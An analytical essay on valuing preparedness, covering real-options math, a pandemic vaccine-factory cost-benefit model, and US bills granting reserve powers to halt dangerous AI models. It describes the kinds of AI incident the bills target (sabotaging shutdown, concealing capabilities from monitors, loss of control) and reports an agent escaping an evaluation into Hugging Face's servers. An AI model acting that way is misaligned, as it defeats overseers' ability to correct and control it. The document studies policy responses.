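Parliament could instead give ministers a power to enact the measure next year, once they know which case they are in. That power pays £75 million in the good case and nothing in the bad one. A trader could get the same payoffs by buying 625,000 of the shares and borrowing £47.62 million at 5 per cent interest. This would cost £27.38 million today, so the power is worth the same amount. This valuation does not use the 50 per cent probability, because the share price already reflects what traders believe.

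A binomial lattice repeats this step many times. The underlying asset moves up or down in each short period, and the analyst works backwards from the end, comparing at every point the value of exercising with the value of continuing to hold. For an option that the holder can exercise only at the end, shortening the periods leads to the Black–Scholes formula:

value = A·N(d₁) − K·exp(−rT)·N(d₂),

where d₁ = [ln(A/K) + (r + s²/2)T] / (s√T) and d₂ = d₁ − s√T.

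Here A is the asset's value today, K the cost of exercising, T the time in years, r the riskless interest rate and s the volatility. N is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts d₁ and d₂ into numbers between 0 and 1.

An analyst could force the preparedness case into this formula. A would be the $6 billion expected loss that acting now averts (5 per cent of $120 billion), K the $10 billion cost of acting, and T five years. With no discounting, the option is worth $0.2 billion if volatility is 20 per cent, $1.2 billion if it is 40 per cent and $3.2 billion if it is 80 per cent. With holding costs of $1 billion, the government should reject the option at 20 per cent volatility and buy it at 40 or 80 per cent. An analyst can estimate a share's volatility from its past prices, but no such prices exist for averted AI disasters.

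The formula also assumes that value moves smoothly, whereas the tree has a small chance of an enormous loss and a large chance of none. It further assumes that the holder exercises the option whenever doing so pays, even though the government's possible failure to act is the most costly problem in the tree. *Reality Check for Real Options* similarly says that companies may lack the discipline to end a failing project promptly. The article also quotes two real options specialists, Nalin Kulatilaka and Martha Amram, who say other frameworks work better when financial markets do not price the risks involved.

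*Real Options Analysis and the Assumptions of Corporate Finance* rejects this objection, arguing that the lack of a traded asset is no obstacle wherever a manager already accepts ordinary discounted cash flow, which also requires assumptions about what an untraded project is worth. That reply seems fair for a mining company. It is much weaker for a government preparing for an AI disaster, because Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, find that proposals to regulate AI do not lend themselves to standard cost-benefit analysis.

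Analysts can also treat the project as a traded asset, or take volatility from an industry index and put it into Black–Scholes. *Reconciling Real Option Models* calls the second method mechanically simple, but repeats a warning from the consultant and academic Adam Borison that subjective estimates are inconsistent with replication. In *Real Options Analysis*, Borison (2003) found that the assumptions behind different real-options methods vary widely and even contradict one another.

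*Valuing Risky Projects* shows that option pricing and decision analysis must give consistent results when used correctly, but using them correctly is difficult. In the share example, the measure has an implied discount rate of 16.7 per cent. An analyst who applied that rate to the power's average payoff of £37.5 million would value it at £32.1 million, which is too much, because the power is riskier than the measure. The right rate is about 37 per cent, but the analyst can work that out only if they already know the market answer.

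Cave and Gibson see an advantage in real-options models because they depend less than decision trees on estimated probabilities. HM Treasury warns that real options analysis typically requires such estimates and can introduce "spurious accuracy". These claims are compatible because a model can do without estimated probabilities only when a market price already reflects them. No such price exists for AI preparedness, so the Treasury's warning applies.

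Another advantage of decision trees is that anyone can check them. Cave and Gibson give one for a regulation that would gain £100 million or lose £120 million with equal probability, an average loss of £10 million. They split it into an enabling law, which gains or loses £10 million, and a second measure that ministers adopt only if the law goes well. They value the staged version at £5.56 million, but their printed sum comes to £1.1 million, or £4.4 million if one adds the £10 million gained when the enabling law succeeds. Staging still turns an average loss into a gain, but a smaller one than they report.

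For a minister, break-even analysis is probably the most useful of these methods, because officials may have a view on whether the exercise probability is above 35 per cent even if they cannot say whether it is 45 or 60. Gibson and Tang consider break-even analysis alongside real options and the precautionary principle, and suggest borrowing a standard measure of regulatory risk from environmental policy. Such a measure would help a ministry compare AI programmes. Caution alone would not settle the choice in the tree, since a cautious person could favour either preparing or acting now.

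### Is a 95 per cent chance of waste acceptable?

Winter and Bullock are right that a measure with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing can be worth its cost. The programme in the tree is worth funding even though it has a 97.5 per cent chance of not paying for itself.

Their claim that the remaining 5 per cent would justify the cost "a thousand times over in expectation" requires success to be worth far more than the break-even amount. With a 5 per cent chance of success, a measure that costs $1 billion breaks even if success is worth $20 billion, but a thousandfold return requires success to be worth $20 trillion. The programme in the tree returns about $2.1 billion on holding costs of $1 billion, before counting false alarms. For it to return a thousand times its holding costs, the loss at stake would have to be about $57 trillion instead of $120 billion.

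Winter and Bullock could reply that a change on the scale of the industrial revolution involves sums like that. If so, the programme could be worth funding even with a very small chance of success. But they extend the argument to measures that only "marginally improve the odds", and a marginal improvement may not justify its cost even when the stake is huge. Suppose the stake is $100 trillion and a successful measure improves the outcome by one part in ten thousand. Success is worth $10 billion, and a 5 per cent chance of it is worth $500 million, half the programme's cost.

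Choosing the right measure also matters more when the stakes are larger. Suppose the potential loss is $10 trillion and a government has the votes to pass only one of two bills. Ministers would use the power created by the first bill with probability 0.5 and the power created by the second with probability 0.2. Under the tree's other assumptions, the first bill averts an expected $175 billion in losses and the second $70 billion. Both easily justify their cost, but choosing the second gives up $105 billion in expected benefit.

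Other dangers compete for the same resources. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) consider a society facing several possible catastrophes, including nuclear terrorism, pandemics and climate change. They show that even if averting each one would be worth its cost on its own, society should not necessarily avert them all, because the value of each policy depends on which others society adopts. A billion dollars over five years is small beside a large country's budget, so these dangers compete more for political effort than for money. A minister who spends a year on an AI bill cannot spend it on pandemic readiness.

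Bullock (2026), in a later article under his own name, calls the case "overwhelmingly strong" for anyone who sees even a small chance of such systems within about 15 years. He also admits he cannot promise that nobody will abuse the new powers or that everyone will agree on when AI is advanced enough to need regulation. Abuse would make false alarms more likely or more harmful, and disagreement would make exercising the option less likely. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) likewise describes regulation as both reducing risks and creating new harms. The problems Bullock admits do not defeat his argument, but they mean that a small chance of transformative AI is not enough by itself to justify the investment.

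### Buying several options

A government would normally buy more than one option, and their combined value is seldom the sum of their separate values. Suppose it adds a second capacity to the one in the tree, and either could avert the loss alone. Each works with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and averts an expected $2.1 billion, so adding the two gives $4.2 billion.

Adding the two capacities' expected benefits gives too high a total, because the government cannot avert the same loss twice. If the capacities fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 58 per cent, and together they have an expected benefit of about $3.5 billion. If both depend on the same minister's decision, and only their decay is independent, the chance falls to 45.5 per cent and the expected benefit to $2.7 billion. The second capacity then adds only $0.6 billion, less than its $1 billion holding cost. If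 both also rely on the same staff, the second may add nothing.

British officials have made this mistake with ordinary regulation. Cave and Gibson report that the committee they sat on rejected the impact assessment for a bill on digital markets and consumer rights. The department had not properly considered how cooling-off periods would interact with rules that made subscriptions easier to cancel, so it risked counting the same benefits twice.

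Valuing capacities separately can also understate their worth when they depend on each other, as legal powers and expert testers do. Each could look like a waste of money even if the pair was well worth buying.

Where several options share a weak point, a government may do better to fix it than to buy another option. Raising one capacity's exercise probability from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the expected loss averted from $2.1 billion to about $3.4 billion. Adding a second capacity that depends on the same hesitant minister increases it only to $2.7 billion.

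## Cost-benefit models of pandemic readiness

Economists who study pandemics can replace most of the decision tree's invented figures with estimates, because epidemics have left a long record of deaths and costs. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, ask whether the world should build vaccine factories before the next pandemic or wait until one starts.

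### From old epidemics to expected losses

They begin with data from Marani and colleagues on 476 significant epidemics since 1600, of which 271 have records of both deaths and duration. An epidemic's intensity, i, is the number of people it kills each year per thousand people in the world. Severe pandemics are too rare to count directly. The economists therefore use four centuries of data to estimate how much rarer large epidemics are than small ones, and only the latest 20 years to estimate how often epidemics of any size arrive. Seven of those 20 years had a detectable epidemic. In any year, the chance of an epidemic of at least intensity i is then

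0.35 × 0.38 × [1 + 1.41(i − 0.001)/0.0113]^(−1/1.41).

Here 0.35 is seven years out of 20, 0.38 is the share of epidemics large enough to leave a record, and the rest describes how quickly the chance falls as severity rises. For Covid-19, the paper uses an intensity of 0.32, which gives a yearly chance of about 1 per cent, or one such pandemic in 105 years.

That frequency is uncertain. The paper also attributes 21.3 million deaths to Covid over three years, which is about 0.9 deaths per thousand people a year, not 0.32. At 0.9, the same formula gives one such pandemic roughly every 220 years. By contrast, *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, a chapter by Glennerster, Che and colleagues in a World Bank volume, cites a forecast of three pandemics at least as severe as Covid every century. These two estimates differ by a factor of more than six.

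The fitted distribution also has such a heavy tail that average intensity would be infinite without an upper limit. The expected loss therefore depends on the limit the economists choose. They set it at 17.8 deaths per thousand people a year, based on the highest credible estimate for the 1918 flu. Raising the limit to human extinction more than doubles the expected loss.

Glennerster and colleagues value each life at $1.3 million to express deaths in money. They estimate lost output from a line fitted to just five outbreaks, and assume that lost schooling rises in proportion to lost output, as it did during Covid. The combined losses average $712 billion a year, nearly three quarters of it from deaths. Changing one assumption at a time gives totals from $356 billion to $2.1 trillion.

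### What the factories are worth

The proposed programme spends $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year on upkeep. It buys the capacity to make 24 billion courses of vaccine a year, which, with some further building during the pandemic, should be enough to vaccinate 70 per cent of the world within six months. (The World Bank chapter gives this figure in doses, but the article's unit costs add up to $60 billion only for courses.) The programme includes more capacity than eight billion people would otherwise need because manufacturers have to start before anyone knows which vaccines work. The model assumes that 30 per cent of capacity backs a successful vaccine, 40 per cent can switch to one after a delay, and the other 30 per cent is useless in that pandemic.

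The alternative is to wait until a pandemic starts and then build as fast as possible. This has a net present value (the value today of future benefits minus future costs) of $231 billion. The programme has a net present value of $735 billion, so preparing adds $504 billion. Nearly all of that gain comes from reaching 70 per cent coverage about seven months earlier.

The model allows for failure in several ways. It includes a 20 per cent chance that no vaccine succeeds. It also halves the harm that vaccination could avert, because people may refuse the vaccine, doctors may find good treatments, or a new technology may make the factories obsolete. The gain survives fairly harsh changes to these assumptions:

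| Change to the model | Gain from preparing ($bn) |
|---|---|
| No change | 504 |
| Pandemics arrive half as often | 293 |
| Vaccines can avert 30% of the harm, not 50% | 288 |
| 20% of capacity backs a successful vaccine, not 30% | 425 |
| Discount rate of 6%, not 4% | 328 |
| Discount rate of 2%, not 4% | 1,045 |
| No cap on severity short of extinction | 1,255 |

These tests change one assumption at a time, but the paper's formulas would still give a gain of about $160 billion even if pandemics arrived half as often and vaccines could avert only 30 per cent of the harm. Pandemics would have to be 20 times rarer before waiting became the better choice. That margin is much wider than the disagreement about how often pandemics occur, so a government can buy the factories without resolving it.

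The model also helps answer Croy's complaint that advice to buy flexibility doesn't specify how much to buy. Spending $30 billion at the start gains $303 billion. Another $30 billion adds $201 billion, and it takes a further $53 billion to add the same amount again. On these figures the proposed programme is too small, though Glennerster and colleagues warn that a much larger one might run into political limits and rising costs that the model leaves out.

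The World Bank chapter also gives a measure that doesn't put a price on a life. If we count only the deaths it prevents, the programme costs about $4,000 per year of life saved, a third of average income per person worldwide.

### Who should pay

If the United States built its share of the factories alone, it would gain $61 billion, or $183 per person. Brazil would gain $15 billion, or $70 per person. The Development Innovation Lab at the University of Chicago estimates the United States' gain at $47 billion, or $141 per person, apparently from an earlier version of the model. The difference of almost a third is large, but building the factories would be worthwhile under either estimate.

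One country's factories also help its neighbours, because a prepared country can compete less for scarce equipment during a pandemic and supply others once its own people are vaccinated. Each government therefore has some reason to let others build. That reason weakens if every government waits, because competition for equipment becomes fiercer and a country gains more by preparing alone. Glennerster and colleagues conclude that some countries would invest without a treaty, but that the world as a whole would probably invest too little. They add that a country is more likely to join a treaty if it believes the treaty would collapse without it.

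The World Bank chapter distinguishes research from manufacturing. Every country can use the same scientific discovery, but a factory cannot fill two orders at once. A contract that only reserves part of an existing factory therefore makes other countries wait longer, while one that pays for a new production line eventually helps them.

### Faster vaccines or more factories

Investment can also speed up vaccine development. *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026), from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), calls for vaccines to be ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a dangerous pathogen. CEPI funds vaccine development, so it has an interest in the result. It cites modelling in which this speed would have prevented more than 8.3 million Covid deaths and $1.4 trillion in lost productivity. *Impact of the 100 Days Mission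 for vaccines on COVID-19* (2024) estimates that it would have averted 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021, or 11.01 million if countries had also invested in manufacturing and health systems. Both estimates concern a pandemic that happened and a disease for which vaccines worked. They show the value of readiness when it is needed, but a finance ministry also has to know how likely it is to be needed.

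In a 2026 preprint, modellers estimated the costs and benefits of faster vaccine development and extra manufacturing capacity for a new coronavirus related to SARS. In a pandemic of a severity expected once in 30 years, reserving factory capacity for two billion more doses a year would cut losses by only 2 to 2.7 per cent, at a cost of $1.1 billion a year. Getting a vaccine ready in 100 days instead of a year would cut them by 8 to 10 per cent, for about $10 billion spent over 15 years. Doing both would cut them by 12 to 15 per cent, somewhat more than the sum of the two effects, because developing a vaccine quickly is worth more when factories are ready to produce it.

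This need not contradict the case for factories, because the reservations in the preprint mostly set aside existing capacity, whereas the $60 billion programme builds more. In the preprint's scenario where only the reservation changes, rich countries vaccinate 40 per cent of their people one week sooner and the poorest countries 17 weeks sooner, so rich countries may be reluctant to pay for the reservation.

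The modellers also considered a vaccine that protects against many related coronaviruses. CEPI's *New study shows all-in-one coronavirus vaccines could save millions of lives* explains that governments could stockpile this vaccine and give it to the most vulnerable while scientists develop one for the specific virus. In the preprint, the broad vaccine cuts losses by about 9 to 10 per cent. The advance research would cost roughly $0.3 billion, and using the vaccine in a pandemic would cost many billions more. An imperfect vaccine that is cheap to develop and ready on the first day does about as well as an expensive effort to speed up the specific one.

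### Will governments use what they bought?

Glennerster and colleagues assume that all governments, whether or not they prepared, mount a full vaccination campaign whenever a pandemic is at least half as intense as Covid. The model therefore compares two levels of capacity among equally decisive governments. It omits the case of a government that has the capacity but hesitates to use it, although the United States entered the Covid pandemic with a written playbook that officials did not use.

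The paper's figures allow a rough correction. Factories that nobody used in a pandemic would still cost about $44 billion at present value, after rental income. Suppose governments use them with probability q, and otherwise build in a hurry as if they had not prepared. The gain, in billions of dollars, is then roughly

548q − 44,

where 548 is the $539 billion of extra benefit plus about $9 billion saved on emergency construction. The programme breaks even when q is 8 per cent. In the invented tree, the break-even exercise probability was 35 per cent, because the possible benefit was only about three times the cost, compared with twelve times here. Doubts about whether ministers will act are therefore a strong objection to a programme with a modest return and a weak one to a programme like this.

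The break-even probability of 8 per cent depends on the model's assumption that drug companies rent the factories between pandemics and so cover 70 per cent of the cost. If the factories stood idle, they would cost about $147 billion and the break-even probability would rise to 27 per cent.

The model also assumes that somebody pays for upkeep every year, possibly for decades. Under its formula, a pandemic severe enough to trigger the programme occurs about once every 65 years. At the assumed depreciation of 8 per cent a year, unmaintained capacity would shrink by more than half in ten years. Governments have not sustained this kind of spending so far. Fleming, Smith and colleagues found that public funding for coronavirus vaccine research surged early in the pandemic and had fallen steeply by 2025. Some vaccine plants held in reserve also failed when Covid came.

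### What carries over to AI

Lead time is the part of pandemic models that applies best to AI. It took about two years from the detection of Covid to produce enough vaccine for 70 per cent of the world, and most of that time went into expanding production rather than discovering or approving a vaccine. A government facing a dangerous AI system may likewise know what it wants to do long before it has the staff and legal powers to do it, as Australia found in November 2026.

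The distinction between vaccine research and factories also applies to AI. Methods for testing AI models resemble the research, since every government can use them once somebody has paid for them. Expert testers are more like factories, because a specialist on retainer to one government may be unavailable to another in the same week. Governments add a good deal to the world's readiness by training new experts, but little by outbidding each other for the few who exist. Between emergencies, testers can do routine evaluations, much as the factories make ordinary vaccines, and this work spreads their cost and keeps their skills current.

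Private incentives to prepare are weak for both pandemics and AI. Covid vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that the capacity to make one more course a year was worth $5,800 to society in early 2021. Similarly, a company that bears little of the harm its AI system does to others has little reason to pay for a quick response to that harm.

Vaccine candidates based on the same technology tend to fail together, as do government powers over AI that depend on the same minister. The World Bank chapter estimates that, of six Covid vaccine candidates in late trials in August 2020, the four with the best individual odds had a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Replacing one of the four with a less promising candidate based on a different technology raised that chance to 66 per cent.

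The estimate of how often disasters occur does not apply to AI, because it depends on the ratio of small epidemics to large ones having stayed stable since 1600. Researchers can count AI incidents, including Australia's, but they have no good reason to expect a stable ratio of minor breaches to catastrophes while AI systems change every few months.

Severity is an even harder problem. With vaccines, raising the cap on pandemic severity from the 1918 flu to human extinction multiplies the estimated gain by two and a half, but the programme is worth funding either way. With AI, people disagree mostly about where to set the cap. An analyst who sets it at the worst AI accident so far will find very little spending worthwhile, while one who includes extinction can justify almost any amount.

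The effect of a response to AI is also unknown. The model uses a curve from Covid in which vaccinating the most vulnerable 13 per cent of people prevents about 40 per cent of the harm. Nobody has measured how much harm an AI testing team, or a power to halt training, would prevent. Any such measurement might soon become inaccurate, because a company, unlike a virus, can read the government's plan and move its training run abroad.

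## Legal texts: reserve powers over AI and the bills that would create them

By early December 2026, members of Congress had drafted two detailed bills that would let a cabinet secretary halt a dangerous AI model, but Congress had enacted neither. A drafted bill saves the time needed to write one later, but it gives nobody the right to act. An enacted reserve power gives an official that right, even if it goes unused for years. The European Commission has held such a power over general-purpose AI models since August 2026. Early in 2026, the US Department of War invoked a reserve power against Anthropic under a law that Congress had written for another purpose, and people who fear that new powers over AI would be misused can point to that case.

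### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would cover an AI system only if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. These conditions leave out models that a company uses only in-house or only publishes for download. They may also leave out a new model, which would have earned nothing the previous year.

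Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. These requirements don't cover training, so a company that shut down a model might still be free to continue building its successor.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, presents the ability to throttle a system as a requirement, but the bill's text only requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to *consider* requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving users to an earlier version. The bill should go further on these measures. If hospitals and banks depend on a model, a secretary who can only turn it off will hesitate, so the power is less likely to be exercised.

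The secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage;
- concealment, by the system, of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
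- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only one of the four clauses requires any victims, so the secretary does not have to wait for a disaster, even though the clauses are in the past tense. Catching a model hiding something from its monitors would be enough, but evidence that a model could help somebody make a pathogen would not, because nothing has happened yet. The loss-of-control clause is so broad that, read literally, it covers a programming agent that strays from its assigned task.

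A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. A company that received an order would have to comply as soon as practicable and preserve the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It could ask the secretary within 48 hours to reconsider. If the secretary didn't reply within five days, the request would count as refused, and the order would stay in force throughout. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would have no expiry date. Defying it could cost $20 million a day, so a company that only just met the revenue test would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days. Other violations could cost $2 million a day.

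### Incidents that begin inside a test

None of the four kinds of incident counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately provoking a system to find its flaws. The exclusion makes sense because developers provoke bad behaviour in tests all the time. If they had to report every instance, they would overwhelm the department with reports, and they might test less.

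But the exclusion may also cover the incident most closely associated with the bill. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began in an internal evaluation, with a model OpenAI had not released. OpenAI could therefore argue both that the incident happened during a test and that the bill did not cover the model because nobody else could use it.

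The government would have a decent answer to the first argument. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent that has reached another company's servers is no longer in one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could rely on that phrase instead. The second argument looks harder to answer without changing the definitions.

The drafters probably did not have this case in mind. The copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the breach may have hastened the bill's introduction but cannot have shaped that text. The bill seems easy to fix by excluding whatever stays inside the test environment and counting anything that affects an outsider.

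### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925 on the same day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) mostly concerns transparency and audits, but section 8 creates a power to suspend a model.

| | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
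| Which models | Over $100m of computing, offered to others, at least $500m in revenue | More than 10²⁶ training operations, whatever the developer's revenue |
| Trigger | An incident has occurred | "Imminent catastrophic risk" |
| What an order can stop | Operation and user access | Development, deployment and internal use |
| How long it lasts | No limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
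| Highest civil fine for defiance | $20m a day | $10m a day |

The FRONTIER Act covers unreleased models because it applies to development and internal use. It also handles testing better, because developers would have to report any loss of control of a model, and the exception for evaluations applies only to a model that deceives its developer. The Hugging Face breach would probably have been reportable. An order to suspend the model would have required much more. There would have to be a catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few listed causes, such as help with a weapon, an autonomous cyberattack, or a model evading control.

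The word "imminent" may limit this trigger less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a risk can be present today even if the harm is years away. A court might insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but if it did not, a secretary could suspend a model for a much more distant danger than the sponsors seem to intend.

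The secretary can first issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without notice if the danger leaves no time for it. The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order requires a written finding, and the secretary must issue the order while the provisional one is still in force. If both sides use all their time, the decision comes on day 40 and the provisional order lapses on day 45. If the secretary did not issue a final order within those five days, another provisional order would be possible only if the facts had materially changed. This restriction protects developers from repeated temporary bans, but a newly created office may not be able to act quickly enough to meet the deadline.

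The largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside auditors. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The government would then learn of a danger sooner, and the secretary would find it harder to claim ignorance later. The referral does not oblige the secretary to act, however. Both bills say the secretary "may" issue an order, so how likely the power is to be used depends on the officeholder's willingness to use it.

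### From July to December

Both bills went to House committees and stayed there. The only attempt at quick passage was in the Senate, for a different bill, the AI Emergency Button Act from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. It would have required a kill switch that the companies controlled themselves. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported Kennedy's view that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the November elections and probably also in the session after them.

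On 16 September Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, which any single senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky did. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul said Congress should understand the technology better first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. He offered a bipartisan study committee instead, which Kennedy rejected as more delay. Paul had a point about scope, since a vague mandate could cover much harmless software, but the thresholds in the House bills address this concern. A study committee would not by itself give anyone the ability to act on its findings.

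Senators of both parties had already predicted that nothing would pass. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*, quotes Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." If he is right, a draft bill is useful mostly because it would be ready at that moment, when Congress would otherwise have to write one in a panic.

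Congress recessed for the elections without voting on either House bill. Democrats then won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

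Lieu wanted the outgoing Congress to pass his bill in the lame-duck session, before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Meanwhile, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes.

A legislature can move quickly once enough members agree, so a shortage of time does not fully explain the delay. On 1 December the House voted 249 to 176 to give final passage to a bill of nearly 500 pages on energy and infrastructure permits, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026). Senators had introduced it only in September, although Congress had argued about the subject for years. Having a finished draft does little to produce agreement among members.

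Any bill that has not passed by 3 January lapses, though its sponsors can reintroduce the same text. By then Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post in the House Democratic leadership. But the new majorities are too small to override a presidential veto, so the lead time for either power remains unknown.

### Rights to information

A law that only imposes reporting duties is less burdensome in most respects. If the danger never comes, companies will have spent some staff time and published some documents, but no official will have had the chance to shut down a harmless product.

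Several states already have such laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter ordinary deadline of 72 hours. Trahan's office lists both laws, along with Illinois's SB 315, as closely related state laws on frontier safety.

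The usefulness of these duties depends on their definitions. Under SB 53, a developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that takes data from a government portal without hurting anyone, as in Australia, would not meet that condition. The FRONTIER Act uses much of the same wording but drops the injury requirement. That change would probably give officials far more warning, since minor failures are more common than fatal ones.

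Even a reporting law can meet strong political opposition. Utah's HB 286 would have required safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but the White House told the state senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" and considered the bill "unfixable". The bill died in the state senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.

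### Definitions that can change

The Kill Switch Act has the same $100 million threshold as California's vetoed SB 1047, so cheaper training could make it obsolete too. The bill addresses this risk by requiring the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

Officials may raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but may not lower them. They must take account of advances in efficiency, yet such advances are the best reason to lower the computing threshold, since they let developers build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations. If such a model fell below the threshold, only Congress could bring it within the law. The ban on lowering thresholds gives small developers some certainty, but it removes some of the government's capacity to act later,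 which the Act is supposed to provide.

The secretary can rewrite the Kill Switch Act's definitions each year, using any factor he or she considers relevant. This makes the Act more durable but also easier to abuse, because the secretary could change the definitions to target a particular company.

### Pre-empting the states

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. Trahan's office says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws, though a court might question whether an obligation already in force counts as "new".

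Pre-emption appeals to companies that want one national rule instead of 50. Lieu has presented that choice to the industry, but Broadband Breakfast reports that he would reject a bill that barred states from setting stricter rules than the federal standard.

The timing is a problem even for someone who prefers national rules. The pre-emption clause has no start date, so it would normally apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would then have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. For part of that year, neither the state duties nor their federal replacements might be in force.

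Pre-emption also makes the ability to act depend more on a single decision-maker. State laws are partly independent options, because a governor can enforce one when a federal secretary won't. A federal law that replaced them all would have to be considerably better than each of them to make up for the lost options. The bill reduces this problem slightly by letting state attorneys general request some of the federal reports.

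So far the administration has tried to override state AI laws without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order in December 2025, a legislative framework in March 2026 and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission in July. Trahan's outline, published on 19 November, would override weaker state laws but keep the more protective ones. That would preserve most of the states' option value, but someone would have to decide which laws are more protective, and companies would presumably challenge those decisions in court.

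### Would officials misuse these powers?

In February 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in the interests of national defence. They then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation made under a different statute.

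Opponents of reserve powers can reasonably ask what hostile officials would do with a kill switch, and the wording of the Kill Switch Act strengthens that concern. The Act's examples of a loss of control include a system that acts against the instructions of its "developer or operator" in a high-stakes setting. Suppose the armed forces operate a model, and it refuses an instruction because its developer trained it to refuse. A hostile secretary could call that a covered incident and issue an order under the Act. The developer would reply that the model behaved as intended, and might well win, but the secretary's order would remain in force while the court considered the case.

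Time limits are one safeguard against abuse of these powers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a secretary must justify a suspension again every 90 days, whereas an order under the Kill Switch Act could last indefinitely. Neither bill has a sunset clause, which would make the power itself expire unless Congress renewed it. Such a clause would give a later Congress a chance to withdraw a power that officials had abused, but it would also let the power lapse through inattention, perhaps just before somebody needed it.

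Court review is another safeguard, but the Anthropic case suggests that it works unevenly. One court acted within weeks, while another let a similar measure stand for the time being. The FRONTIER Act would delay review further by barring courts from hearing challenges to a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until a final order replaced it. A developer could lose up to 45 days of business to an order with no good basis. Letting a court suspend the order immediately would prevent that, but it would also let a company keep running a dangerous model during the litigation.

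Narrow triggers leave less room for pretexts, but they miss some real dangers. The best trigger would probably combine the FRONTIER Act's list of causes with a clearer account of how soon the harm must be expected. Under that bill, federal officials, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through section 8. This would prevent them from stretching an older law for that purpose. It would not have protected Anthropic, because the department was not claiming that Claude threatened a catastrophe. The restriction would also stop anyone else in the government from stepping in on those grounds if the Secretary of Commerce refused to act.

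Kennedy would avoid government misuse by leaving the shutdown switch with the companies. This relies on a company to shut down its own product, at its own expense, when it may be the only one that knows there is a problem.

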